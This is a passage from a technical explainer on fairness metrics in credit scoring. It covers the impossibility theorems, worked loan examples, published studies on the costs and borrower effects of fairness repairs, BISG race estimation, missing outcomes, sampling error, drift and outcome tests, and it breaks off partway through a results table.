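For Group A, the right-hand side is 3.545 × 0.2 × 0.9615 = 0.682, which matches the FPR we counted directly. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The only useful exception is a lender that approves no defaulters, which has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups.

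Chouldechova showed this for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, one such tool, COMPAS, was nearly twice as likely to rate black defendants high-risk as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Both claims were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova also showed how these unequal errors lead to harsher penalties for one group when courts punish people with high-risk ratings more severely.

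Statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold when base rates differ, but the lender may have to refuse good applicants to satisfy both. In the worked example, it could approve all 300 people in Group B's top band and 300 of the 700 in Group A's, chosen by lottery. It would then approve 30% of each group, and 90% of the borrowers in each group would repay. However, it would approve 45% of Group B's repayers and only 35% of Group A's. Compared with a lender that approves everyone in the top band, it would turn away 400 top-band applicants from Group A without making any more loans in Group B.

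### The conflict for scores

All of this concerns yes-or-no decisions, and one might hope to escape by judging the score instead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within groups. Their version is slightly stricter than the usual one, because it requires that a score of 0.6, for example, mean that 60% of people with that score repay, in each group.
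2. Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
3. Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

To see why, add up everyone's scores in one group. If the score is calibrated, 100 people with a score of 0.6 have a total score of 60, and 60 of them repay. The same goes for every other score, so a group's total score equals its number of repayers, and its average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Then

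p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which we can rearrange to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left-hand side is also the same, and the base rates must be equal. The exception is when y is 1, which would mean dividing by zero. In that case x is 0, and the score predicts perfectly.

In the worked example, repayers have an average score of 0.83 in Group A and 0.69 in Group B, and defaulters have an average score of 0.60 in Group A and 0.465 in Group B. Dividing the defaulters' average by one minus the repayers' average gives about 3.5 for Group A and 1.5 for Group B, which matches the number of repayers per defaulter in each group.

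The proof does not depend on the scoring method, so it applies to a neural network, a loan officer and a model that uses race. It also shows that a calibrated score cannot have a standardised mean difference of zero when base rates differ, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

### Repairing the worked example

The table shows what happens to the other metrics if the lender in the worked example closes one gap by changing only whom it approves in Group B.

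| | Approval rate | Approval rate among repayers (TPR) | Approval rate among defaulters (FPR) | Repayment rate among approved (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 96.2% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Group B, before any repair | 70% | 85.0% | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| Group B, for statistical parity | 90% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 63.3% |
| Group B, for equal opportunity | 92.3% | 96.2% | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Group B, for predictive parity | 38.6% | 53.6% | 16.1% | 83.3% |

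Approving 200 people from Group B's bottom band achieves statistical parity and nearly achieves equal opportunity, but it adds 140 defaults. It also roughly doubles the gap in repayment rates among approved borrowers, from 10 points to 20, and the lender now approves would-be defaulters more often in Group B than in Group A.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender must approve 577 of Group B's 600 repayers (96.2%). It already approves 510, and the other 67 must come from the bottom band, where only three in ten repay. To reach them, the lender has to approve about 223 more people, of whom about 156 default. It then approves a larger share of Group B than of Group A, because more of Group B's repayers have low scores and are hard to tell from defaulters.

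To satisfy predictive parity, the lender has to make a change in the opposite direction, refusing 314 of the 400 people in Group B's middle band while still approving everyone in Group A's middle band, who have the same score. A lender that used repayment rates as its only fairness metric would therefore have a reason to lend much less to the protected group.

With this score, the lender cannot achieve full equalised odds by matching Group A's error rates in Group B. To approve 96.2% of Group B's repayers, it must approve at least 86.5% of the group's defaulters, compared with 68.2% in Group A. It can achieve equalised odds only by making worse decisions about Group A. One way is to refuse 25 of the 700 people in Group A's top band while approving only 92 or 93 of the 200 in its middle band, who are much more likely to default than those in the top band. More than 130 people in Group A would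 lose their loans without anyone in Group B gaining one.

Each of these repairs leads to different credit decisions for people with the same score because they belong to different groups, which would be disparate treatment in the United States.

### What the repairs cost on real loan data

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured what fairer scoring costs lenders, using seven loan datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones. They built an ordinary scoring model and calculated its profit per euro lent, then applied eight published methods for making a model fairer and measured what changed. The table gives the results for four of the methods and the average for all eight. A minus sign in the last three columns means that the gap between the age groups narrowed.

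| Method | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in repayment rates among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the model in training for depending on age | −4% | −12% | −9% | +202% |
| Resample the training data | −23% | −66% | −61% | +38% |
| Reverse uncertain decisions in favour of the younger group | −31% | −75% | −75% | +264% |
| Adjust decisions to achieve equalised odds | −60% | −26% | +11% | +408% |
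| Average of all eight methods | −22% | −13% | −2% | +159% |

Narrowing the gaps in approvals and errors tended to widen the gap in repayment rates, shown in the last column, which is roughly what we would expect from Chouldechova's identity. The direction of the change was the same for all eight methods and matters more than its size, because percentage changes can look large when the original gap was small. The method designed for equalised odds was the most expensive and did not even reduce the gap in error rates on new applicants.

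Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of fairness. Bringing the gap in error rates below 0.2 reduced profit by 4.91% on average, while closing the gap entirely reduced profit by more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

That conclusion depends on whether 0.2 is a reasonable level. The measure averages the gap in FPR and the gap in TPR. On this measure, the lender in the worked example has a gap of 0.16, so it would already pass, even though it refuses Group B's repayers nearly four times as often as Group A's. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so a value of zero does not guarantee equalised odds. The researchers also argue that regulation permits some unfairness, citing an 80% rule in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Act contains no such rule.

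### What the repairs do to borrowers

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether borrowers are better off when a lender has to meet a fairness metric. In its model, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls, usually by more, if they default, while the score of someone the lender refuses does not change. Liu and colleagues use this model to calculate how each lending rule changes a group's average score.

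In the worked example, suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes off 150, the same ratio that Liu and colleagues used. A loan then raises scores in the top band by an average of 52.5 points (0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150), but lowers them by 15 in the middle band and 82.5 in the bottom band. Under the lender's original rule, Group B's average score rises by about 10 points. If the lender approves 200 people from the bottom band to achieve statistical parity, the average falls by about 7 points instead, even though the change was meant to help Group B.

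Liu and colleagues show that enforcing either statistical parity or equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the circumstances. The risk of lowering it is greatest when the protected group is a small share of applicants, because the lender then earns most of its profit from the larger group. The lender keeps approving the larger group at about the rate it prefers and lowers the cutoff for the smaller group until the metric is satisfied. Neither metric is always safer for borrowers. Equal opportunity can lead the lender to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group if it was already approving a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's.

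In this model, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but only because the researchers assume that a default hurts the lender more, relative to a repayment, than it hurts the borrower. The lender in the worked example violates that assumption because it profits from loans that 40% of borrowers fail to repay, and the middle band would be better off without its loans.

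In the model, a refusal does the applicant no harm, although in practice it may mean a lost job or a more expensive loan elsewhere. A person's credit score is also only a rough measure of how well they are doing. Still, the model shows that a lender can't assume a smaller gap is good for the protected group. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead choose whichever rule raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. This would require a reliable prediction of how loans affect borrowers.

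### Approximate versions

Lenders rarely need gaps to be exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem therefore does not rule out nearly meeting all three when the groups' base rates differ only a little. If the base rates were 78% and 76%, a lender that satisfied equalised odds by having Group A's error rates for both groups would have approval rates about half a percentage point apart, which few people would notice. With the base rates in the worked example, the gap would be nine times as large.

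Kozodoi and colleagues found that models with small gaps in approval rates nearly always had small gaps in error rates too, with a rank correlation of 0.95. They infer that several fairness criteria can be approximately satisfied at once, and that a lender need only monitor one of the two gaps. Much of this correlation follows from how they measured the gaps. A group's approval rate is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR, and their measure of the error-rate gap is the simple average of the TPR and FPR gaps. A high correlation also shows that the gaps tend to shrink together, but it is little evidence of how far they can shrink. Models with smaller gaps in approval rates tended to have slightly larger gaps in repayment rates among approved borrowers.

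### Choosing between the metrics

The impossibility results do not favour any fairness metric. They are no more a reason to reject statistical parity as a goal for credit than to reject the metrics that conflict with it. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict. They conclude that, outside a few special cases, people can reasonably criticise any set of risk scores as biased.

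People who choose a metric have to argue from what happens to applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues prefer equalised odds because wrong refusals and wrong approvals both harm applicants, in different ways. They reject statistical parity because it may lead lenders to give loans to people who will default, and predictive parity because a lender can satisfy it while refusing many more creditworthy applicants in one group than in another. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on how bad a default is compared with a refusal, which is likely to differ between, say, a small emergency loan and a mortgage.

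### Base rates can be wrong, and they can change

The proofs take the groups' base rates as given, but lenders only estimate them. If past records make one group look less creditworthy than it is, part of the apparent conflict comes from bad data. Liu and colleagues found that when a lender underestimates a group's scores, a fairness constraint is less likely to harm that group, because the lender was already approving too few of its members. For example, if 60% of Group B's bottom band would repay rather than the estimated 30%, approving 200 of them would result in 80 defaults rather than 140.

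Lending itself may also change base rates, since a loan can pay for training that leads to a better job. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) used credit-score data to simulate repeated lending to racial groups. Under equal opportunity, both groups improved over time. Under statistical parity, the advantaged group did worse at first, but both groups eventually ended up better off than they started.

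Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extend the model of Liu and colleagues to ask whether a fairer lender might also be more profitable once its loans have changed applicants' scores. They simulated 500,000 applicants using FICO data on black and white Americans, and varied the weight the lender gave to fairness, defined as reducing the refusal rate of the group refused most often. When repayment raised a score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, a lender that gave fairness a moderate weight did better than one that gave it little or no weight. This policy lowered the cutoff for black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. Some of the new borrowers repaid, their scores rose, and they became profitable customers the next time they applied.

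The result was different when the lender tried to equalise refusal rates and was willing to refuse more white applicants to do so. The losses on white applicants, who were 88% of the total, outweighed the gains, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. All of these simulations assume that a borrower whose score rises by 75 points becomes as reliable as people who already had the higher score. If repaying one loan improves the score more than it improves the borrower's finances, the lender's gain will be smaller. The lender also has to use a different cutoff for each race.

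Valdrighi and colleagues cite work by Seamus Somerstep and others showing that when decisions change the population, metrics that conflict on current applicants may become compatible. This would not help a lender with a compliance review next month, because the review covers the lender's current applicants.

### When the regulator names no metric

Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the research literature, with no consensus on which to prefer. They also say that regulators, judges and lenders lack tools for examining the problem systematically. A lender whose regulator prohibits discrimination without naming a metric has to choose one. If base rates clearly differ between its applicant groups, it should expect to fail some of the other metrics.

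Passing or failing one metric is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of whether a model is fair. An internal policy that requires a model to pass every metric is unworkable when base rates differ substantially, because staff could comply only by setting very loose limits or by testing too few applicants to detect real gaps. It makes more sense to select one main metric for each product, set the acceptable gap, and record the reasons before anyone sees the results. For example, a lender might choose equal opportunity for small loans because its main concern is refusing people who would have repaid.

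The lender should still calculate the other metrics and be able to explain the gaps, because a regulator, journalist or claimant may use a different one. A lender that chooses its metric after seeing the results is in a much weaker position, because it may appear to have picked a metric it passed.

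## The data the metrics depend on

A lender has to calculate any of these metrics from data on real applicants, which is less complete than the data in the worked example, where every applicant's group and outcome were given. Outside mortgages, a US lender usually does not know its applicants' race, and no lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. A lender may also have too few applicants for a reliable average, and next year's applicants may differ from those it had when it tested the model.

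### Why lenders rarely know an applicant's race

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and sex, so metrics for mortgages can use self-reported data. Regulation B allows other lenders to ask for this information only in a self-test, an inquiry made specifically to check the lender's own compliance, and they must tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that such self-tests are very uncommon, and cite the suggestion that lenders fear the data would strengthen claims against them. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, considered lifting the ban on asking but decided against it in 2003 because it worried that some lenders would use the information to discriminate and that others would collect it too inconsistently for it to be reliable.

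Lenders and regulators estimate race from other information, and lenders usually keep the estimates away from the people who build the models. Estimating race is mainly an American practice, since European law puts tighter limits on handling data about race or health.

### How BISG estimates race

The standard method for estimating race in US fair lending work is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to calculate a probability for each race. Researchers developed it to study differences in health care. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) explains how the bureau builds the estimates and reports that they are more accurate than estimates from surname or address alone.

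The formula is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

where r is a race, s a surname and g a small area such as a census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, from a table the Census Bureau publishes. P(g | r) is the share of the country's members of race r who live in that area.

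Suppose 50% of the people with an applicant's surname are black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. She lives in a tract of 1,000 black, 2,800 white and 200 other residents, in a country of 40 million black, 200 million white and 80 million other people.

| | Share of people with her surname | Share of the group living in her tract | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 25 per million | 12.5 | 66% |
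| White | 45% | 14 per million | 6.3 | 33% |
| Other | 5% | 2.5 per million | 0.1 | 1% |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 18.9. Her address raises the probability that she is black from 50% to 66%, even though her tract is only a quarter black, because that share is twice the national one. The real method uses six categories of race and ethnicity.

The formula is exact only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Relatives with the same name often live near each other, and the broad racial categories include groups that differ from one another. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income.

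The census tables are also imperfect, because the census undercounts minorities and the surname table omits names held by fewer than 100 people. Even a perfect census would describe residents, while a lender needs to know about applicants. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) found that Hispanic people were 45% of the population of greater Los Angeles but only 17% of applicants for the home loans it studied.

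BISG identifies black Americans poorly. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that black and white Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery. They checked BISG against the race that small business owners reported when borrowing from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic relief scheme. For every black owner the method identified correctly, it made more than two mistakes, either missing a black owner or labelling someone else as black. Marc Elliott, who led the work on BISG at the research organisation RAND, has argued that it was meant for comparing large groups, not for guessing one person's race, according to Auto Finance News.

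### Gender, age, religion and disability

Gender is easier to estimate than race. The Social Security Administration publishes the number of girls and boys given each first name each year. If 9,000 of the 10,000 people with an applicant's name and birth year are female, the lender counts the applicant as 90% likely to be a woman. The platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* used this general method. Most common names belong overwhelmingly to one sex, so errors are less frequent than for race. They occur mostly among people with unisex names and immigrants whose names are rare in American birth records.

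There is no comparable source for religion or disability. The census does not ask about religion, and a name and address reveal little about disability, so a lender that wanted to test for either would have to ask its applicants. Age is easier to test because lenders normally have the applicant's date of birth and could compare people aged 62 and over, whom Regulation B defines as elderly, with younger applicants. Even so, many lenders apparently test mostly for race and sex, so results that show no disparity may cover only some of the groups the law protects.

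### How estimated race distorts a measured gap

A lender can turn BISG probabilities into approval rates in two ways. It can classify applicants, assigning each to one race, usually the most probable or one whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%. Or it can weight them, so that an applicant who is 66% likely to be black counts as 0.66 of a black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each approach goes wrong. In an example adapted from that paper, there are two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants, and the lender's only clue to an applicant's group is the neighbourhood.

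| Neighbourhood | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 80% | 30 | 60% | 74% |
| Low-income | 30 | 40% | 70 | 20% | 26% |

The true approval rates are 68% for Group A and 32% for Group B, a gap of 36 points. Classifying puts everyone in the high-income neighbourhood into Group A and everyone else into Group B, which gives rates of 74% and 26%, a gap of 48 points. This gap is too large because the 30 mislabelled members of Group B are the richer ones, and the lender approves them more often. Weighting gives 60% for Group A and 40% for Group B, a gap of 19 points before rounding. This gap is too small because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same weights, which hides how differently the lender treats the two groups within each neighbourhood.

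Weighting is accurate only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same name and address. If the protected group is approved less often even among such people, weighting understates the gap. Classification has no such simple rule, because several errors bias its estimate in different directions.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They knew the applicants' race but gave both approaches only the census tract. Classification overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Lowering the classification threshold reduced the overstatement, but they warn that this happened because two errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen elsewhere.

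Whether BISG overstates or understates discrimination matters to regulators as well as lenders. The CFPB used BISG in a $98 million case against a car lender, and critics objected that such estimates exaggerate discrimination. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews two earlier mortgage studies that did find overstatement. More recent work on credit has often found the opposite. Greenwald and colleagues studied applications from about 12,000 small business owners on an online marketplace between 2017 and 2019. The approval rate for black applicants was 1.3 percentage points lower than for others when the researchers used BISG, and 2.3 points lower when they judged race from applicants' LinkedIn photographs. They suggest that lenders who know how regulators test have a reason to favour applicants whom BISG rates as likely to be black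 but who are not, which would narrow the measured gap more than the real one. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

Fisher and colleagues measured how estimating race affects the adverse impact ratio (AIR), using 54,248 mortgage applications from greater Los Angeles in 2023. The true ratio for black and white applicants was 0.87. They gave each applicant a surname drawn at random to match their race, and all the common estimation methods produced ratios closer to 1 than the true one. Weighting with standard census figures was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, which would make a ratio of 0.87 look like about 0.97.

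Lenders also use estimated race in regressions, for example to compare interest rates after allowing for credit history. Xin and colleagues show that each group's result then becomes a blend of several groups' results. Suppose white borrowers pay 10% and black borrowers 12%, but only 70% of the people labelled black are black, and 5% of those labelled white are black. The average rate will be 11.4% for people labelled black and 10.1% for those labelled white, so a gap of 2 points will look like 1.3. This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are random. In North Carolina car insurance data, the researchers found that the errors varied with an area's wealth and racial make-up, and could enlarge a gap as well as shrink it.

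*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared seven methods of estimating race by measuring racial gaps in the use of fintech lenders across 267,212 Paycheck Protection Program loans whose borrowers had reported their race. A version of BISG that adds first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, while another method understated it by about 30%. BISG reversed the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The paper cites a 2023 paper by Sergey Chernenko and David Scharfstein on the limits of algorithmic measures of race as an earlier warning. It contrasts its result with that of *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, which found that estimated race reliably showed the direction of gaps among users of a ride-hailing service.

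One correction, by McCartan and colleagues, compares people who live in the same area but have different surnames, assuming that surname is related to the outcome only through race. In a test on North Carolina voters, the share of black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher than the share of white voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting and 48.5 with the correction. In the comparison by Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, the same correction was accurate to within a few points for black, white and Hispanic borrowers but less accurate for Asian borrowers, probably because surnames also indicate a family's country of origin.

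Fisher and colleagues propose a simpler correction, based on how steeply approvals fall as the estimated probability of being black rises. In their Los Angeles test it cut the typical error from 10.6 points to 2.2, although they had generated the surnames in a way that satisfied the method's main assumption. The correction fails when an address affects approval for reasons other than race. In the two-neighbourhood example, it would give an impossible gap of 120 points.

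*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimates based on proxies for protected class generally can't determine the size of a disparity without further assumptions. A lender that reports a single AIR based on BISG therefore overstates its precision. It can at least calculate the ratio by both classification and weighting. If only one of the results indicates a problem, the lender can't yet tell whether there is one.

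### Missing outcomes and reject inference

Even a lender that knows every applicant's race cannot calculate equalised odds, because it never sees whether the people it refused, or those who turned down its offer, would have repaid. The platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* gave its auditors repayment records for 79,251 loans made in 2019 and a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals. An auditor could calculate repayment rates from the loans and approval rates from the applications, but not what share of the applicants who would have repaid were approved.

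In the worked example, the lender knows that 750 of its borrowers in Group A and 510 in Group B repaid. It refused 100 people in Group A and 300 in Group B. If none of the people it refused would have repaid, it approved 100% of the repayers in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, it approved 88% of Group A's repayers and 63% of Group B's. Without further assumptions, the gap in equal opportunity could be anything from 37 points against Group B to 12 points in its favour.

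Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders usually assume that they would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same data. This is reasonable if the lender based its decisions only on the data it recorded. But if loan officers approved some weak applications because of something they noticed in an interview, those borrowers are probably better risks than the people with identical records whom the officers refused, and the estimate will be too optimistic.

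With a strict cutoff, no approved applicants have the same scores as the refused ones, so the lender has to estimate repayment among the refused by extending the trend among the approved. Repayment falls from 90% in the top band to 60% in the middle one, and a straight line gives 30% for the bottom band. That happens to be correct in the example, and it gives the 11-point gap calculated earlier. But the lender's records would be the same if half of Group B's refused applicants would have repaid, which would make the gap 19 points, or if only a tenth would have, which would make it 2 points.

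Some lenders buy credit bureau data to see how the people they refused did on loans from other companies. The data help but leave out anyone who could not borrow elsewhere, and the other loans may have had different terms. The most direct method is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the lender in the example did this for one refused applicant in 20, it would make 20 extra loans, of which about 14 would default. Only 15 of the loans would go to Group B, so that group's observed repayment rate could easily fall anywhere from 7% to 53%. A useful estimate would require many more loans, which would increase the lender's losses.

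### How past decisions affect the labels

The records a lender does have also depend on its earlier decisions. Suppose its staff used to approve Group B applicants only with a branch manager's personal recommendation, and did not record the recommendations. The Group B borrowers in its files would then be safer than Group B applicants in general, and a model built on those files would overestimate how many new applicants from the group will repay. If the lender instead refused nearly everyone from certain neighbourhoods, the model would have almost no examples from them and would have to predict their residents' repayment from patterns found elsewhere. One such pattern might be a link between a short credit history and default, which may be weaker where few people have ever been offered credit.

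The label can also be biased. A lender might give late payers in Group A time to catch up but quickly record those in Group B as defaulters. If this affects one in ten of the 510 borrowers in Group B who eventually repaid, the group's recorded repayment rate falls from 73% to 66%. A model trained on these records may learn to give lower scores to people who resemble members of Group B, and a calibration check would not detect the problem because it compares the scores with the same records. Prices can have a similar effect. A borrower with a higher interest rate has larger payments and is more likely to miss one, so a group that the lender overcharged in the past may look riskier than it is.

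A lender can look for these problems by comparing how staff treated late payers in each group, and by checking whether a group's repayment rate changes under another definition of default. Statistical parity and the AIR don't use repayment data, so the problem in the labels doesn't affect them, but they can't reveal it either.

### How much the AIR varies by chance

Suppose a small lender receives 240 applications in a quarter, 200 from white and 40 from black applicants, and that everyone has the same 50% chance of approval. Its true AIR is 1. The ratio it observes will differ, and the usual approximation for the spread works with the logarithm of the ratio:

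standard error of ln(AIR) = √[ (1 − p_B) / (p_B × n_B) + (1 − p_A) / (p_A × n_A) ]

Here p is a group's approval rate and n its number of applicants. The standard error of the log of the AIR is √(0.025 + 0.005) = 0.173. In 95% of quarters, the observed AIR will be within 1.96 standard errors, or between about 0.7 and 1.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding white applicants would barely reduce it.

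The lender's AIR would fall below 0.8 in about 11.5% of quarters, even though it treats everyone alike. The chance of at least one such result over four quarters is nearly 40%. Conversely, if the lender's true approval rates were 50% for white applicants and 37.5% for black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, it would still observe a ratio of 0.8 or more over a third of the time.

These figures assume that the lender knows every applicant's race. A lender that has to estimate race has less information. When Chen and colleagues classified mortgage applicants only if one race had a probability above 90%, they had to leave out 63% of the applications.

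A lender with few applicants can combine data from several quarters. Over two years, the lender above would have 320 black and 1,600 white applicants, and the range would narrow to between 0.89 and 1.13. The lender should report this range along with the ratio. But combining quarters makes sense only if the model, the cutoff and the applicants stayed much the same over the period.

### Drift

Drift occurs when the conditions in which a lender uses a model diverge from those in which it tested the model. One form is a change in who applies. Suppose the lender in the worked example starts advertising through a budgeting app, and a year later Group B has 200, 350 and 450 applicants in its top, middle and bottom bands instead of 300, 400 and 300. The lender has not changed the model or the cutoff, and the score is as accurate as before, but Group B's approval rate falls from 70% to 55% and the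 AIR from 0.78 to 0.61.

The relation between scores and repayment can also change. If layoffs hit an industry that employs many people in Group B, the repayment rate in that group's middle band might drop from 60% to 50%. The AIR would stay at 0.78 even though the score would no longer be calibrated and the repayment rate among Group B's borrowers would fall from 73% to 67%.

A change in applicants shows up in approval rates within weeks, but repayment takes much longer to measure. A lender that defines default over 24 months can calculate predictive parity only for people who applied at least two years ago, and an older model may have scored them. Missed payments in the first few months provide an earlier but rougher signal.

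Estimates of race also become less accurate over time. McCartan and colleagues note that births, deaths and moves make census figures out of date from the day they are published. If a neighbourhood's population changes while a lender keeps using the old tables, the lender's AIR may rise or fall even though its decisions are the same. A lender that updates the tables should recalculate past ratios with them before comparing those ratios with current results.

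## When unequal outcomes do not settle whether there is discrimination

Even with complete and current data, discrimination is only one of several possible causes of a gap between groups. The lender in the worked example uses the same accurate score and the same cutoff for everybody, but still has gaps in both approvals and defaults. Auditors have developed better tests than a raw comparison, but these can also mislead.

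### Why average repayment rates mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, in which an auditor compares how often each group repays its loans. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, Becker reasoned, the lender must be approving only exceptionally good black applicants. The outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

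*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the outcome test fails. Some white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, some black applicants have a 99% chance, and everyone else has a 50% chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance, 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its black borrowers will repay. An auditor using the test would conclude that the lender held black applicants to a higher standard, although it applied the same threshold to everyone.

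Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Marginal borrowers are those who only just qualify, and their repayment rate shows how strict the lender is. A group's average repayment rate also includes people who qualified easily, so it depends on how many of them the group has. In the worked example, the marginal borrowers are in the middle band. In both groups, 60% of them repay, although the groups' averages differ.

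Equal averages can also occur when a lender applies different standards to the two groups. It would pass the outcome test, for example, if it achieved predictive parity by refusing most applicants in Group B's middle band and none in Group A's.

An auditor could avoid the problem by comparing only marginal borrowers, but outsiders rarely know where the cutoff is. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a threshold test that jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the cutoff applied to it. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading. Jung and colleagues, who include two of the threshold test's inventors, caution that the threshold test's results depend partly on assumptions in its statistical model.

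### Regressions with too few or too many controls

Auditors also use regression, a statistical method for estimating how much race matters to a decision after allowing for factors such as income and credit history. The estimate depends heavily on which factors the auditor includes.

An auditor's regression can show discrimination where there is none if it leaves out something the lender considered, such as payment history, that is related to race. Jung and colleagues regard such gaps as typical. Automated lending makes them more likely, because underwriting models often use thousands of variables that lenders keep secret. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, leaving out some of these variables can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is.

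If an auditor's regression controls for every input to a race-blind model, it will show no effect of race, because race cannot change the decision once those inputs are held constant. This is true even if the model relies on a variable that excludes most black applicants for no good reason.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres used *Griggs*, the employment case from which disparate impact law developed, to show how controlling for a variable can hide discrimination. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma rule was the practice the court had to judge.

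Redlining shows the same thing in credit. Suppose the lender in the worked example refuses everyone from one postcode, although the people who live there repay as reliably as others with the same score. In the middle band, 20 of the 200 applicants in Group A and 200 of the 400 in Group B live in that postcode, so the lender approves 90% of Group A's middle band and 50% of Group B's. An auditor who allows only for the score will find a gap of 40 percentage points, but one who also allows for postcode will find no gap, because the lender treats both groups alike within each postcode.

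Jung and colleagues propose that auditors adjust only for risk. The auditor first uses all the available data, including race and postcode, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, then compares the lender's approval rates across groups for applicants with the same estimated chance. Postcode therefore affects the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict repayment. Finally, the auditor checks how much the result would change if some unrecorded factor had influenced the decisions.

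One study of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police compared search rates among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the gaps were much larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded factor. In lending, this method requires estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, which is usually the number an auditor is least sure of.

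### A test based on profit

When a lender sets a separate price for each borrower, an auditor can compare the lender's rate of return on each group. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, wants to earn 8%, and loses the whole amount if a borrower defaults. It must charge 13.7% to a borrower with a 5% chance of default, because 0.95 × 1.137 = 1.08, and 27.1% to a borrower with a 15% chance. A safe group and a risky group will then have very different default rates and interest rates, but the lender will earn 8% on average from both. Infra-marginality is therefore much less of a problem for this comparison.

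If the lender misjudges a group's risk, its return on loans to that group will change. If it charges 13.7% to a group in which 7% of borrowers default, it will earn only 5.7%, because the borrowers are paying too little for their risk. An unusually high return would suggest that a group is paying too much.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel applied this test to the fintech platform's 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. For each group, they added up the money the platform lent and received each month and calculated the annual return, weighting borrowers by their estimated race and sex.

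| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
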